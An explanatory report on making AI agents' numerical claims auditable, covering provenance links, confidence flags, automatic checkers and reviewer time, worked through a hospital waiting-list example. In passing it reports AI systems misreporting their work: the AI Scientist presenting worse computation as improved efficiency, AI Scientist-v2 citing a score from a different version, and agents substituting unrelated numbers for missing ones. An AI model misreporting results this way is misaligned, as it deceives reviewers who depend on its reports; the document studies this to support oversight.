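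A writer can sometimes avoid the problem by splitting a sentence. "Waits rose in Region A and fell in Region D" contains two claims, and each can have its own passage. A total can't be split. The 412,000 needs ten passages. At the pace of the CSIRO participants, who read three in 33 seconds, the official would spend almost two minutes reading them before adding anything up. HANSEL found 86.3% of the pages that its researchers had marked as evidence. If a system with that success rate missed passages independently, it would find all ten in 23% of cases. The official also needs to see the calculation, for instance through a link from the total to the ten numbers behind it.

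### Evidence that the agent left out

Missing evidence is useful to a reviewer if it leaves a visible gap. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent asked to find the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia. Its answer came from the model's training, not from any page it had visited. HANSEL would have had no evidence to display for that answer, and the user would have seen from the empty screen that it needed checking.

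The same could happen with the median wait in Region C. No document contains the 94-day figure, so an accurate display would leave the space beside the claim empty, and the official would see the problem in a few seconds. A search that always returns three paragraphs, like the one in the CSIRO experiment, would fill that space with text about hip replacements, and the official would have to read all three to learn that none contains a median. The software should be able to return nothing, and should print "no supporting passage found" when it does. In Kambhamettu and colleagues' design, an unsupported phrase has no highlight, and a tired reader could easily overlook that.

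The space beside a correct figure may be empty because the software missed the evidence. HANSEL missed about one evidence page in seven. Each miss can cause a false alarm, so the reviewer also needs a link to the whole document.

If only part of the evidence is missing, the display shows no gap. For the 412,000, it would show ten genuine passages whose figures add up to the total. Showing longer passages wouldn't reveal the footnote about overlapping lists, because the footnote is in a document that the agent didn't cite for this claim. To find it, the software would have to search the other documents for anything that affects how the lists can be combined.

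## Tying each figure to a data cell or a calculation

A reviewer can confirm a figure from a passage only if the source prints that figure, and agents often report figures that aren't printed in any source. If a regional report gives an average wait of 11 weeks and the agent writes 77 days, the conversion is right, but an official who searches the report for "77" finds nothing. The same happens when the agent turns "18.6" in a table headed "thousands of patients" into 18,600, or adds up ten lists.

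The digits of a figure copied from a table match the source, but they can mislead without their labels, as the 71 days does for Region B. Whether a figure is copied or calculated, the reviewer needs to know which cells it came from and what the agent did to them.

### A reference in place of a number

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, devised a method called SymGen, in which the AI model doesn't type the numbers itself. It works in four steps:

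1. A person or program supplies the data as named fields. The average wait in Region B might have the name `region_b.average_wait.2025` and the value 83.
2. The model reads the fields and writes its text, but puts a field's name where the number belongs. It can do this directly, or write an ordinary draft first and then replace the numbers with names.
3. A program swaps each name for the stored value, so the reader sees "83 days". If the model names a field that doesn't exist, the program can print "undefined".
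4. The program keeps the link between the number and the field. When the reader moves the mouse over the 83, a label describes the field and the program highlights the matching cell in the data table.

The model can also write a calculation, such as the sum of a basketball team's points in two quarters. In one output, it added 1 to the values for no reason. The reader could see the "+ 1" in the formula, but an ordinary sentence would have hidden it.

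Three of the researchers checked the references in summaries of 20 basketball games and judged more than 99.5% of them correct. A simpler program, which searched the finished text for each value in the data and linked any match, got only 35% to 46% right. A game has more than 600 fields on average, and the same number can appear in several of them. Storing the link while the model writes is therefore much safer than guessing it afterwards.

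SymGen assumes that the data are already in a table and correct. An agent that reads 25 documents has to build that table first, and if it misreads a figure, SymGen will insert the wrong value. Comparing two independent extractions could catch some of these mistakes.

### Sixty people looking for one wrong number

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested the links on 60 people recruited online. Each person compared four summaries of basketball games with the full table of statistics and decided whether each summary matched. Two of the four had hover links. The researchers had put an error in about half of the summaries by switching one reference to another field whose value differed by no more than two. People earned a reward for each right answer.

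| | With links | Without links |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per summary | 1.98 minutes | 2.50 minutes |
| Confidence in the answer, out of 5 | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Ease of reaching it, out of 5 | 4.14 | 3.63 |

People were equally likely to find the errors with and without links. In an exit survey, 72% agreed that the links made them more confident, and 83% agreed that the links made the task easier.

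The links didn't help people find more errors, which is surprising because the labels exposed every error. In a practice example, the text credited Stephen Curry with 38 points, but the label showed that 38 was his team's three-point percentage. People without links could find the same errors by searching the table, though one wrote that "it just took longer to find each piece of data". The study was also small, with only about 60 faulty summaries in each condition, so it could easily have missed a ten-percentage-point difference in the share of errors caught.

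In the formula for errors caught, the links increase the share of figures checked but don't change the catch rate. If they saved the official the same proportion of time as they saved the participants, careful reading would take about 95 seconds per figure instead of two minutes. The official could then check 12 or 13 figures instead of ten and expect to catch 1.3 errors instead of 1. The saving could be larger when the evidence is in 25 separate documents, since the participants had all of theirs in one table.

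### The right value from the wrong cell

SymGen rules out mistyped values. It would also rule out invented ones if the software rejected every number that the model types as ordinary text, but SymGen allows such numbers. The model can still choose the wrong field, or write the wrong words around the right one. If the hospital report could contain only inserted values, the five errors would turn out like this:

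| Wrong figure | What the software does | What the label reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 94 days, Region C | Finds no field with a median and prints "undefined" | Nothing, but the gap is obvious |
| 38%, Region F | Inserts the value from the national audit | The correct source |
| 71 days, Region B | Inserts 71 if the agent picks the 2023 cell | The year 2023 |
| 12,400 patients, Region H | Inserts 12,400 if the agent picks the forecast | The word "forecast", if the data include it |
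| 412,000 patients in all regions | Adds ten cells correctly | The ten cells and the sum |

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a way to check numbers that the model types itself. Each value in the data has an ID, along with its indicator, country, date and unit. The model has to write the ID beside the number, and the software that displays the text compares the number with the stored value. A match gets a check mark, a mismatch gets a warning, and a number without an ID gets no mark.

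A check mark shows only that a figure matches the data, so the rest of the sentence may still be unsupported. In Solatorio's example, the model wrote that economic growth in the Philippines in 2024 "is projected to be 5.69%". The software issued a warning because the database had 5.69201612823412 and the rule required an exact match. A rule that permits rounding would have avoided this false alarm, but it would also have given the sentence a check mark, even though the retrieved data contained nothing about a projection.

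The 71 days would also earn a check mark if the agent cited the 2023 cell, because the number matches that cell. An official who took the mark as approval of the whole sentence would be worse off than with no mark. Solatorio warns about this overconfidence and leaves how users respond to the marks for later research. *FinVeriQA* (2026), a system for financial questions, has a similar gap. Its code rejects any draft with a number missing from its computed notes, but doesn't check that the number belongs to the right company.

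One remedy is to fix more of each claim before the model starts writing. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two systems in which software printed the numbers. In one, the model chose which fields to print. In the other, software fixed each claim's source, numbers, direction (such as an increase) and how strongly the text could state it, and the model wrote only the connecting sentences.

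Each system wrote repeated reports on the same brain-scan results. The numbers overlapped by 61.1% across reports when the model chose the fields and by 98.5% when the software fixed the claims. Fan and colleagues point out that repeated reports can all contain the same wrong number. In reports on clinical trials, human reviewers found that the system with model-chosen fields reversed the direction of the result in 17 of the 119 reports with a clear direction. The system with fixed claims reversed none of 116, which was nearly guaranteed because the software had stored the correct direction before the model wrote anything.

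For Region B, the software could insert the year from the same cell as the value. The sentence would then read "The average wait in Region B was 71 days in 2023", which is true but out of date. Another option is to check the finished text. *From Forecasts to Auditable Reports* (2026), on monitoring the risks of housing guarantees, describes separate checks for the value, unit, period and direction of each claim. An analyst then looks at the claims that fail.

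### A record for a calculated figure

A calculated figure doesn't come from a single cell, so it needs a record of the calculation. *NumTrace* (2026), an audit of financial research agents, requires the agent to supply a formula for every number, along with the ID of each input and the factor that converts the input to a base unit, such as 1,000 for a table in thousands of dollars. An input can be the result of an earlier calculation with its own record.

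An agent shouldn't be able to write the evidence for its own figures. The software in *Vibe-Trading* (2026) accepts a calculated number only if the formula produces the stated result and every input is backed by evidence. Files that the model wrote or edited don't count as evidence. *VeriFin* (2026) describes software that recomputes financial figures from company filings and labels each one verified or violated. It applies neither label if an input or an approved formula is missing. When a figure fails, the software lists the conflicting values or conditions, so the reviewer knows where to look.

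Repeating a calculation checks the arithmetic but not the choice of formula. The business reporting system in *From Question-First to Analyst-First* (2026) reruns the database query behind each number and withholds any number it can't reproduce, but the paper cautions that a match doesn't prove that the query measures the right thing. For example, adding up the ten hospital lists again gives 412,000 every time, whether or not adding them is the right way to get the total.

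To expose the double counting, the record has to include what each input counts and what the formula assumes:

| Part of the record | Agent's first version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity claimed | People waiting in regions A to J at the end of 2025 | The same |
| Inputs | Ten regional totals | The same ten totals, and 23,000 people on two lists |
| Source cells | Document, page, row and column for each total | The same, and the footnote in the national document |
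| Unit of the inputs | Entries on a regional list | Entries on a list; people on two lists |
| Formula | A + B + … + J | A + B + … + J − people on two lists |
| Assumption | Nobody is on more than one list; no evidence | Nobody is on more than two lists |
| Result | 412,000 | 389,000 |

The official doesn't need to see all of this at once. A line under the sentence could read "Sum of ten regional lists. Overlap between lists not checked." Clicking on it would open the ten totals in one table, each linked to its cell. The software has already added them up, so the official can skip the 40 minutes of opening documents and go straight to checking whether the lists overlap. If the official asks the agent whether anyone is on two lists, it can search all 25 documents and find the footnote.

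This works only if the record has a place to state whether the groups overlap. If an agent labels both the inputs and the result "patients", it hides the possibility that some people were counted twice. One safeguard would be a rule that any sum of people across groups must include evidence about overlap or a note that nobody has checked. This rule is a suggestion based on the example and has not been tested.

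The record can also help a reviewer check the forecast for Region H. One of the forecast's ten inputs is the region's actual waiting list at the end of 2025, which might be 13,900. Elsewhere, the report gives 12,400 for the same region and month. If the software stores the region, measure and date with every figure, it can find the two values and show them side by side.

Such records can cover a whole report. *VeriGraph* (2026) includes a report on payments data with 33 final claims, each linked to the computation that produced its number.

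Some figures come from charts and have no cell to link to. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, found that AI models could usually rebuild the rows and columns behind a chart but struggled with precise values when the chart had no data labels. One interviewee, who trains disease-progression models on chart data, said an AI model often repeated the same value in several consecutive cells. For a figure read from a chart, the record could store the image with the relevant point marked, and the report should call the figure an estimate.

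### Four measures of how easy a report is to audit

In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) propose four measures for research agents. They assume that the agent builds a provenance graph, a network that connects sources to reasoning steps and those steps to claims. Each connection has a label, such as "supports" or "contradicts".

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to their sources / all claims |
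| Provenance soundness | Pairs of claim and cited source with *v* > *τ* / all such pairs |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the report discloses / all conflicts between sources |
| Audit effort | (*T*₁ + *T*₂ + … + *T*ₙ) / *n* |

In the formula for soundness, *v* is a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly the source supports the claim, and *τ* is a threshold that depends on the field. In the formula for audit effort, each *T* is the number of minutes an expert needs to check one of *n* sampled claims.

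Suppose each of the 40 figures in the hospital report links to one source, and a link counts as a complete path. Coverage is then 40/40, or 100%, because even the invented 94 days has a link. Soundness is 35/40, or 87.5%, because the sources of the five wrong figures don't support them. A supplier could truthfully advertise 100% coverage, but the official couldn't use that figure to detect the errors.

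Soundness works poorly for calculated figures. If the national total cites all ten regional lists, the report has 49 pairs of claim and source, and the ten new pairs all fail because no single list supports the sum. Soundness falls to 35/49, or 71%. If the agent then corrects the total to 389,000 and cites the national document as well, soundness falls further, to 35/50, or 70%, even though the report has improved. A fairer test would compare a calculated figure with its whole record.

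Scoring contradiction transparency requires knowing every conflict in the sources, which means comparing 300 pairs for 25 documents. Even a perfect score wouldn't guarantee that the official learns about the double counting, because each regional list is correct for its own region and the footnote doesn't contradict any of them.

If an expert needed two minutes to check each figure, audit effort would be 2, and checking all 40 figures would take 80 minutes. Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating audit effort automatically from the number of steps and sources behind each claim. A low value is not always good, so audit effort needs to appear alongside a catch rate. In the CSIRO experiment, people checked answers fastest with AI explanations but caught the fewest errors.

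Rasheed and colleagues did not test their proposal with reviewers. In their example, adding a visible chain of reasoning to an answer with three claims raises its score from 0.33 to 1 for coverage, from 0.25 to 1 for soundness and from 0 to 1 for transparency. They invented the example to explain the measures, so it isn't evidence that real agents would improve this much.

### Whether logs are enough, and what records cost

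Rasheed and colleagues argue that a log lists what an agent did but not how the evidence supports a claim. They are replying to developers who consider provenance graphs unnecessary because agents already log their searches and actions. They cite an evaluation of the AI Scientist, a system that writes research papers. The system tried to reduce the computation needed to train a model without losing accuracy. Accuracy improved but training used more computation, and the system's paper still presented the result as improved efficiency. The evaluators spent hours going through code and logs to work out what had happened.

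This reply is convincing for conclusions but less so for figures. A log that contains the inputs, formula and result of a calculation is already most of a provenance record, but it lacks a link from the sentence in the report to the matching line of the log.

Critics also object that graphs take too much work to maintain in long projects. Rasheed and colleagues point to agents that used graphs as memory and solved more tasks at lower cost, and argue that automatic checks take milliseconds while manual checks can take more work than writing the report. But those agents used graphs to solve problems, so their results are weak evidence of how much work it takes to keep records for a reviewer.

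Fan and colleagues provide more direct evidence. With one model, their system with fixed claims took 77 seconds per brain-scan report, compared with 112 seconds when the model wrote freely, and it processed about 40% less input text. But their system started from finished statistical results. An agent that reads PDFs would first have to extract every cell with its labels, which would probably take most of the time and computation.

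### Numbers that trace to a log

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, developed by Google researchers, that runs experiments and writes papers about them. The agent tags each sentence that contains a number with a line of its experiment log. A program then extracts the number from the sentence and compares it with the number on that line, allowing a difference of up to 5%.

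In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims (98.1%) passed. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms. For example, the program had treated the "80GB" in a description of a computer chip as an experimental result. After checking the failures by hand, Meng and colleagues found at most two to four real mismatches and put the corrected pass rate at about 99%.

This rate measures traceability, not accuracy. The 5% tolerance is generous for a report that people will quote, since it would accept 400,000 in place of 412,000. The check also relies on the line the agent chose. When Meng and colleagues audited a rival system, AI Scientist-v2, they found that one of its papers reported a score of 25.39, but the program submitted with the paper scored 22.79. The higher score came from a real test of a different version, so a check against that test's log would have passed it.

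To catch such errors, Meng and colleagues reran the submitted programs. The scores matched in all 12 of the ScientistOne papers they could test this way, and in five of 12 from AI Scientist-v2. The equivalent check for the hospital report would be to look up "Region B, average wait, 2025" in the tables without using the agent's reference, then compare the values.

### People with the data in front of them

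*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied how people check claims when they have the underlying data. Twenty-two people with university degrees, most of them experienced with charts and AI, read an article about the film industry beside a dataset of 1,724 films. A browser extension gave them an automatic AI check, an AI chat, a searchable table and a chart builder.

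The researchers planted six claims in the article: three true, two misleading and one that the data couldn't settle. The table shows how often people and the automatic check agreed with the researchers' labels.

| Type of claim | People | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| True | 42 of 45 | 44 of 45 |
| Misleading | 15 of 29 (52%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |
| Impossible to settle from the data | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
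| All | 76% | 71% |

Most of the mistakes came from one misleading claim, that audiences universally prefer serious stories, which was based on dramas having the highest average rating. People who looked up the rating found that it was right. A link to the cell would also have only confirmed the rating, because the error was in the conclusion.

The participants were still confident, averaging 6.35 out of 7 across all their verdicts. They could see the automatic check's answer, so some of their mistakes may have come from it. The study had no group without the data or the AI tools, and six planted claims are too few to estimate a general catch rate.

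People often used charts to check the AI. They opened the chart tool 55 times after the automatic check had finished, and ten of the 22 people treated a chart they had built themselves as decisive. Sessions averaged 24 minutes and six verdicts, or about four minutes per verdict, including time spent reading the article and finding claims. At that pace, the official would check five of the 40 figures in 20 minutes.

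One participant found building charts "too much of a mental task", and Nguyen-Truong and colleagues observed that people like this fell back on AI tools they trusted less. A tired official might do the same if they had to search a dataset or build a chart to check a figure. The report should therefore open the table at the right cell, with the neighbouring years in view. For Region B, the official would see 71 under 2023 and 83 under 2025.

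## Flags that direct the reviewer to doubtful figures

A table that opens at the right cell makes each check faster, but the official still has to choose which of the 40 figures to check. Flags let the official start with the doubtful ones.

The hospital report could carry four kinds of flag:

| Flag | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Words of doubt | "I'm not sure, but the average wait in Region B seems to have been 71 days." | The agent writes them as part of the sentence |
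| Confidence score | "71 days (62% confident)" | The model states a number, or software calculates one |
| Checker's verdict | "The cited table does not support this figure." | A separate program compares the claim with its source |
| "Not found" | "Median wait in Region C: not found in the 25 documents" | The agent or its software prints this in place of a figure |

An agent produces words of doubt in the same way as the rest of its text, and its training may discourage them. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that the AI models of the time rarely expressed doubt, even when they were wrong. When told to state their confidence, the models got an average of 47% of their confident answers wrong. People whose ratings help train such models also tended to mark down answers that expressed uncertainty.

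*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three ways to get a confidence score. Software can ask the model for a number, use the probability that the model assigned to each word as it wrote, or ask the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree. None of these compares the figure with a document. If an agent misreads the Region B table the same way each time, it will keep answering 71 days, and the score will be high. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring individual phrases, reports that scores based on repeated answers show the least doubt when a model repeats the same invented claim in every answer.

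A checker compares the claim with a document. *Verifiable by Construction* includes the instructions for one that audits medical answers. The checker may use only the quoted passage as evidence, and a contradiction on one point outweighs support on all the others. If it can't decide between two verdicts, it must choose the one less favorable to the claim, which leads to more false alarms but fewer missed errors. Such a checker can detect that the 38% isn't in the annual report for Region F, but it would miss a mistake in the source itself or a footnote in a document that the agent didn't cite.

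"Not found" is the most useful flag for a missing value, because it leaves the reviewer no invented number to approve. But agents seldom use it. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) asked agents for a page's scan number when the search results contained only other kinds of number. Even when those numbers were clearly labeled, only 7 of 120 answers reported that the scan number was missing. The rest gave a different number as the answer.

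A "not found" flag can also be false. Jeffries audited a research system for a historical archive and found that its search tool read only the first million characters of a text, yet still reported "Searched the FULL text" when it found nothing. Fourteen documents were longer than a million characters, and in seven of them at least one word appeared only after the cutoff. A "not found" flag should therefore list what the software searched.

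### A general warning

Like the fine print in Deloitte's report, a warning at the top of the page such as "AI can make mistakes" doesn't help the official choose which figures to check.

General warnings have some use, though. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a general warning with highlighted uncertainty in an experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two hard logic questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw good or bad advice from the AI model GPT-4o and answered again. Some people saw the advice alone, while others saw it with a reminder to verify it or with the model's least probable words highlighted in red and pink.

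On the logic questions, the reminder helped people tell good advice from bad. The highlights made them better at resisting bad advice, but they may also have followed less of the good advice. Neither made their final answers significantly more accurate, and neither helped people tell good advice from bad on the jar task. The reminder's benefit was only just statistically significant, and the researchers did not correct for making several comparisons.

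Those participants had four answers to consider, so they could act on a reminder to verify. An official with 40 figures can't verify them all. Bo and colleagues also expect people to learn to ignore a fixed warning as they see it repeatedly.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

The wording of a doubt affects how people respond to it. In an experiment that Villavicencio and colleagues later used as a model for their own research, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them had help from a fictitious AI system that was wrong half the time. For some people, half of the system's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For others, the phrase was impersonal, such as "It's unclear, but it seems".

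When the AI expressed no doubt, people answered correctly 63.9% of the time. First-person expressions of doubt raised this to 72.8%. Impersonal ones raised it to 67.9%, an increase that could be due to chance. People without any AI did best, at 74.2%.

The system expressed doubt about right answers as often as about wrong ones, so its doubt didn't indicate which answers were wrong, but it still made people more careful. In the group that saw first-person doubt, when the system was wrong, people were right 52.0% of the time if it expressed doubt and 43.6% if it didn't. When the system was right, its doubt lowered their accuracy only from 92.2% to 89.2%.

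In the pilot study *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park tested whether doubt also leads people to open the source. They presented it at a workshop in Seoul in November 2025. Six people each judged 40 quiz answers. Half of the answers began with "I'm not sure", and half had a link to an unrelated page.

People opened the source for 70% of the answers with words of doubt and 30% of those without. After opening it, they accepted 57.8% of the answers whose source matched and 16.1% of those whose source was unrelated. Counting both opened and unopened sources, words of doubt lowered acceptance of answers with an unrelated source from 60% to 50%, a difference of six answers out of 60.

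With six participants, these results are only a hint, and they are hard to reconcile. Together they imply that when people didn't open the source, they accepted roughly nine in ten or more of the answers with an unrelated source, but only about six in ten of those with a matching source. Without opening the source, people had little basis for treating the two differently. The large difference in how often people opened the source is the result most worth testing again.

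### Highlighted words and confidence scores

Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small model. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or a red background on words to which the model had assigned a low probability.

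The highlighted words made people agree with the AI more often, in 73.0% of cases compared with 67.4% without any flags. Agreement rose from 82.7% to 88.6% for right answers and from 51.7% to 57.3% for wrong ones, so people became more willing to accept any answer without getting better at telling right from wrong. Perhaps they assumed that words without a red background were reliable.

People checked less when each step had a score. They clicked on a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without flags, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Some seem to have treated the scores as a substitute for looking at a source. None of the three formats made people's answers more accurate. The experiment used the model's real scores, which are often too confident, so better scores might have helped more.

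Labels for a whole answer also have small effects. In the screenshot experiment by Warren and colleagues, some participants saw the chatbot's answer with a sign of high or low confidence, such as "85%" or "30%". They rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62. The difference was about the same for right and wrong answers.

In the interviews before that experiment, people interpreted confidence scores differently. Some took a score as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One person assumed that a high score meant the system had already checked its answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

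A flag that describes a specific problem, such as "The cited table gives 71 for 2023", should be harder to misread than "62% confident", because the official can see what to compare. This is an inference, since none of these experiments tested flags that describe the problem.

### Can a model's confidence pick out its errors?

Stated confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers a model gives 80% confidence are correct. Calibration varies widely between current models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98% but was correct about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated, but became mildly overconfident when the test buried the evidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions. Two had better confidence scores than the human tester, but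 several did worse than a baseline that guessed at random with suitably low confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones.

For a reviewer, how confidence scores rank the figures matters more than how accurate the scores are. Overconfident scores can still be useful if wrong figures score lower than right ones, but a model that gives every figure 98% doesn't help the reviewer choose which ones to check.

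In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances of solving each of 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, then had it attempt 87 of them. The estimates had an AUROC of 0.714, which means that a randomly chosen solved conjecture had a 71% chance of having a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unsolved one, compared with 50% if the estimates were random.

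If confidence scores ranked the hospital figures equally well, the ten figures with the lowest scores would include about 2.5 of the five errors, compared with 1.25 in a random ten. (This assumes the scores of right and wrong figures follow bell curves of equal width.) The official could expect to catch two errors instead of one in 20 minutes of careful reading.

That result may not carry over to other tasks. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on the narrow task of guessing an author's age. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher for wrong answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cautions that stated confidence may be a learned way of talking, and that calibration may not transfer to specialized subjects. A buyer could test an agent on old reports with known errors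 and see whether it gives those errors its lowest confidence scores.

### How reliable are automatic checkers?

*GauntletScore* (2026) argues that a safeguard can't depend on a tired person remembering to check, so software should check every claim. Its checker splits each claim into parts, gives each part to more than one AI reader, and combines their answers using a fixed rule. The rule starts from even odds and limits the influence of any single answer. On LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark for checking claims against documents, the checker performs as well as the best published ones.

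AI checkers can agree with people almost as closely as people agree with each other. In *FACTUM* (2026), two people assessed 100 of an AI judge's decisions about citations. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.71 with each other and 0.68 with the judge. Both scores still leave a lot of room for disagreement, and the six AI models that labelled the 624 test pairs for Leung and colleagues gave differing labels for factual support on 115 of them.

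False alarms are common when a checker is too literal about numbers. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) describes two AI judges that checked claims against tables. One often marked claims as false because they contained rounded numbers, until the researchers changed its instructions. Most of the other judge's "false" verdicts also came from minor rounding. A report that rounds its figures, such as 18,647 patients to "about 18,600", could collect many such flags.

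A checker can also have enough evidence and still report that it doesn't. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) examines 34 claims that a small model should have confirmed or refuted but labelled "not enough information". The model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. Of those 33, it declined to decide on 15, and automatic rules overturned its verdict on the other 18. For one claim about Labor Day, the model correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted the claim but entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

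A flag should include the passage that the checker read. If the checker has made a mistake, the reviewer can then see the evidence and dismiss the flag quickly.

### Seven or eight flags, four of them real

Suppose a checker flags 80% of wrong figures and 10% of right ones. In the hospital report, it would flag an average of four of the five wrong figures and 3.5 of the 35 right ones. The official would see about 7.5 flags, a little over half of them on wrong figures. One error would remain among about 32 unflagged figures.

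At two minutes each, the flagged figures take 15 minutes to check. If the official recognizes four errors in five, as before, they would catch an average of 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 errors, compared with 1 from checking ten figures at random. They could catch all four if the error that the checker missed was the double-counted total, since careful reading exposes the others.

The share of flags that are real depends heavily on how many figures are wrong to begin with. If *p* is the share of wrong figures, then

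*share of flags that are real = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.1(1 − p))*

| Figures that are wrong | 40% | 12.5% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures, out of 40 | 16 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Figures flagged | 15.2 | 7.5 | 4.6 |
| Flags that are real | 84% | 53% | 14% |
| Unflagged figures | 24.8 | 32.5 | 35.4 |
| Wrong figures among the unflagged | 3.2 | 1 | 0.16 |

When 40% of the figures are wrong, checking every flag takes half an hour and still leaves about one unflagged figure in eight wrong, the same error rate as in the original hospital report before anyone checked it. After checking a few flags, the official will find that most mark real errors, and should then send the whole report back.

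When 2% of figures are wrong, about six flags in seven are false alarms. A reviewer who sees so many may start dismissing flags without looking and miss a real error. The flags have become less useful because the agent now makes fewer errors, even though the checker is no worse. For half of the flags to be real at this error rate, the checker could flag no more than about 1.6% of correct figures.

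Real checkers can produce many more false alarms than the one in this example. Two of the judges that Leung and colleagues tested had false alarm rates of 18% and 47%. If each also caught 90% of wrong figures, the official would see about 11 flags from the first judge and 21 from the second. The 21 flags would take 42 minutes to check. A supplier should therefore publish a checker's false alarm rate and the share of errors it detects.

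### The figures without a flag

The main objection to flags is that an unflagged figure looks approved. *SpanUQ* warns that readers may reasonably assume someone has checked the text that isn't highlighted. In the example, the official would then approve about 32 figures without looking at them, including one that is wrong. Flags are still worth using if the official would otherwise have checked ten figures, but not if the flags are poor or the official would otherwise have read the whole report carefully.

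Better labels can make reviewers less likely to assume that unflagged figures are correct. The display could distinguish figures that the checker compared with a source from those it couldn't check. It could also print the checker's record at the top, such as "misses about one wrong figure in five". A green tick beside every unflagged figure would strengthen the assumption that they are correct.

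The official can also check a random sample of unflagged figures. The software should choose them, because a person tends to pick figures that look odd or are easy to check. How much a sample reveals depends on the number of errors. Eight figures drawn at random from all 40 include at least one of the five wrong ones with a probability of

*1 − (35/40 × 34/39 × … × 28/33) = 0.69*

If only one of the 40 figures is wrong, the probability falls to 8/40, or 20%. The official also has to recognize the error. If one of the five errors is the double-counted total, which careful reading doesn't expose, the chance of drawing at least one recognizable error is 61% rather than 69%.

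Sampling is a poor way to find the last error in a single report. After a good checker has flagged four of the five errors, a sample of eight of the remaining figures would take 16 minutes to check and has about a one-in-four chance of including the fifth error.

Spot-checking unflagged figures works better as a test of the checker over many reports. If officials check two unflagged figures in each of 50 reports, they check 100 in all. If 3% of unflagged figures are wrong and officials recognize four errors in five, they have a 91% chance of finding at least one. If they find none, the rate of errors they can recognize is probably below 3%. An unexpectedly high number of errors would show that the checker misses more than its supplier claims, or that the agent has got worse.

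### Choosing figures by consequence

A flag indicates how likely a figure is to be wrong, but not how much harm the error would do. The official could rank figures by the product of the two:

*priority = chance that the figure is wrong × cost if it is*

Suppose an error in the national total would do the health authority 50 times as much harm as an error in a minor regional figure. In the example, a flagged figure has a 53% chance of being wrong and an unflagged one has a 3% chance. Multiplying the chance of error by the relative harm gives the unflagged total a priority of 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 and a flagged minor figure a priority of 0.53 × 1 = 0.53. The official should check the total first, although it has no flag.

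Checkers may also be less reliable for the figures that matter most. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models on 1,913 claims from answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. If the same is true of agents' reports, an unflagged figure in the summary deserves less trust than one in the background section.

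This approach fits what many people already do. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 38.9% said an important or high-stakes subject led them to double-check. The agent can't always tell which figures a decision depends on, so the official should mark them, preferably when commissioning the report.

In 20 minutes, the official could check the three figures the decision depends on and seven flagged ones. That leaves no time for a random sample, but the office could draw one each week from reports already approved.

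### When the agent and the checker read the same faulty text

An agent and its checker can make the same mistake if they read the same incomplete text. Jeffries's archive held 4,772 documents dated 1920, but the search tool returned at most 20 at a time, and its output began "Found 20 document(s)". An agent could conclude that the archive held only 20 documents from that year, and a checker that read the same output would find the claim supported.

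Jeffries measured this by writing false answers and showing them to three AI models acting as checkers, along with either the original tool output or a version with its limits stated. When the false answer was about how much of a text the tool had searched, how many results existed, or whether a page number was an estimate, the checkers accepted it 90 times out of 90 with the original output and rejected it 90 times out of 90 with the limits stated.

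Using a checker from a different company didn't solve the problem. Jeffries took 46 false answers that agents had written and gave each one to two checkers from other companies. The table shows how often the checkers accepted the false answers:

| Question to the checker | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

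The checkers could recognize all these errors, but only when they had the missing facts and were asked whether the answer was correct. The cases came from known faults in one system, so the percentages don't show how often such errors occur elsewhere.

The hospital report could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the software that extracts tables from PDFs drops the column headings. The agent sees 71 beside Region B and reports it as the value for 2025. The checker finds the 71 in the same table, also without headings, and approves it. If three more AI models voted on the same extracted table, they would approve the figure too.

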